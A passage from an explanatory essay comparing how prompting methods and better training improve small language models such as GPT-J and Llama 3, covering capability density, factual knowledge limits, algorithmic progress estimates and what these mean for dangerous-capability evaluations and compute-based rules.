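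A developer who has trained neither model would also save about 3 × 10²³ operations by training GPT-J, the smaller one. With both sets of demonstrations stored, GPT-J would have to answer about 20 billion items to save the same number of operations in use.

### Small models with better training

Better training has since improved small models more than prompting improved GPT-J. On the school science questions of ARC-Challenge, GPT-3 175B scored 51.5 with 50 demonstrations, and the 6.7B version scored 43.7. Llama 3 8B scores 60.2 with 25 demonstrations and no special prompting. Both results come from comparing the probabilities of complete answers, although the scoring details differ. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of the parameters of GPT-3 175B, and its lead of almost nine points is larger than most of the margins by which GPT-J with AMA beat GPT-3 175B.

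A small model that matches few-shot GPT-3 doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, an 8B model trained on about 6.6 trillion tokens has used as much compute as GPT-3 175B. Small models are now commonly trained on trillions of tokens, so much of the apparent saving in parameters comes from using more compute to train on more text. The developer recovers the cost of that compute later, because a small model costs less to run for each answer.

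Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, made the parameter equivalent into a measure of training quality. They divide a model's parameter equivalent by its actual parameter count and call the result its capability density. A 7B model that performs like a 14B reference model has a density of 2. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest density on five benchmarks grew exponentially:

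$$\rho_{\max}(t) \propto e^{0.007\,t},$$

with t in days. It doubles every ln 2/0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. At that rate, training would take only 16 months to make up for the 29-fold difference in size between GPT-J and GPT-3.

The law can't hold for very long, at least not for every kind of ability. Over three years, it would reduce the required model size almost 2,000-fold, so a model with fewer than 40 million parameters would now match a 70B model from 2023. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates the law with a much smaller reduction, in which a 7B model from 2026 matches a 70B model from 2023 on exam questions. That is a tenfold reduction in three years, or one halving every 11 months. Models smaller than 7B might also match the 70B model, but one with 40 million parameters is very unlikely to. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks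 and the reference models.

Li mainly objects that the law applies to skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but not to facts. A university's founding year can't be worked out from other knowledge, so a model has to store it, which takes about nine bits. Estimates of a model's capacity range from two to four bits per parameter, which would limit GPT-J to 12 to 24 billion bits and GPT-3 to 350 to 700 billion.

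To test this, Li wrote and collected 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts 1.29 points a month. Accuracy rose steadily, however, with the logarithm of the parameter count. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total count predicted knowledge better than the number in use. For DeepSeek-R1, the relevant size is therefore 671 billion parameters for factual knowledge and 37 billion, the number used for each token, for computation.

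One of Li's filters removes any question that a stronger reference model gets wrong and a weaker one gets right. This probably overstates the link between size and knowledge, though it wouldn't obviously hide progress over time. The result also fits GPT-J's performance on Natural Questions, where AMA raised it only to the level of a 10B model.

Estimates of how quickly training compute requirements fall vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the halving time at two months, based on how little compute later models needed to match an earlier model's performance. A commenter on LessWrong objected that newer models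 are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the test items, and these were acknowledged in the reply as important limitations.

GPT-J was trained with about a twentieth of GPT-3's compute. Better training would make up for that difference in 2.7 years if it improved threefold per year, which is close to the lower estimates, and in less than nine months if it improved sixtyfold per year. A prompting gain of that size is therefore equivalent to a few years of progress at most, but the user gets it immediately and without training anything.

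### What this means for capability evaluations

GPT-J had been public for more than a year when AMA appeared. Someone who tested it on release with three demonstrations would have measured 58.8% on RTE. If 70% had been the threshold for concern, GPT-J would have been well below it in that test, then crossed it with AMA's prompting and no change to its parameters. RTE is harmless, but the same thing can happen in tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer.

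Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the best available techniques in such tests and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers can add a safety buffer by acting before a model reaches the level that worries them. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a danger threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks.

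A score is a lower bound only if nothing has inflated it, so an evaluator who searches for a strong prompt needs to test that prompt on fresh items that the model didn't see in training.

The size of the buffer should depend on how fast techniques improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that improvements in techniques applied after pretraining are equivalent to tripling compute each year. A buffer meant to last two years would then have to cover the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute. The estimate is rough, and a dangerous skill could improve much faster or slower than the average benchmark.

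Rules that apply only above a certain model size or amount of training compute would also miss improvements that need little or no extra training. The extra training for the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and AMA took none. A limit on parameters would also exempt an 8B model trained with as much compute as GPT-3 175B.

Training compute remains a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, because pretraining improves a wide range of abilities, while many later techniques help with only a few, and larger models often gain more from the same technique. But a model that passed its tests needs new ones when better techniques appear. A developer that offers a model only through an API can monitor its use and restrict access when a new technique makes it dangerous. The developer can't withdraw a model people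 have already downloaded, so tests before an open release have to allow for techniques not yet invented.
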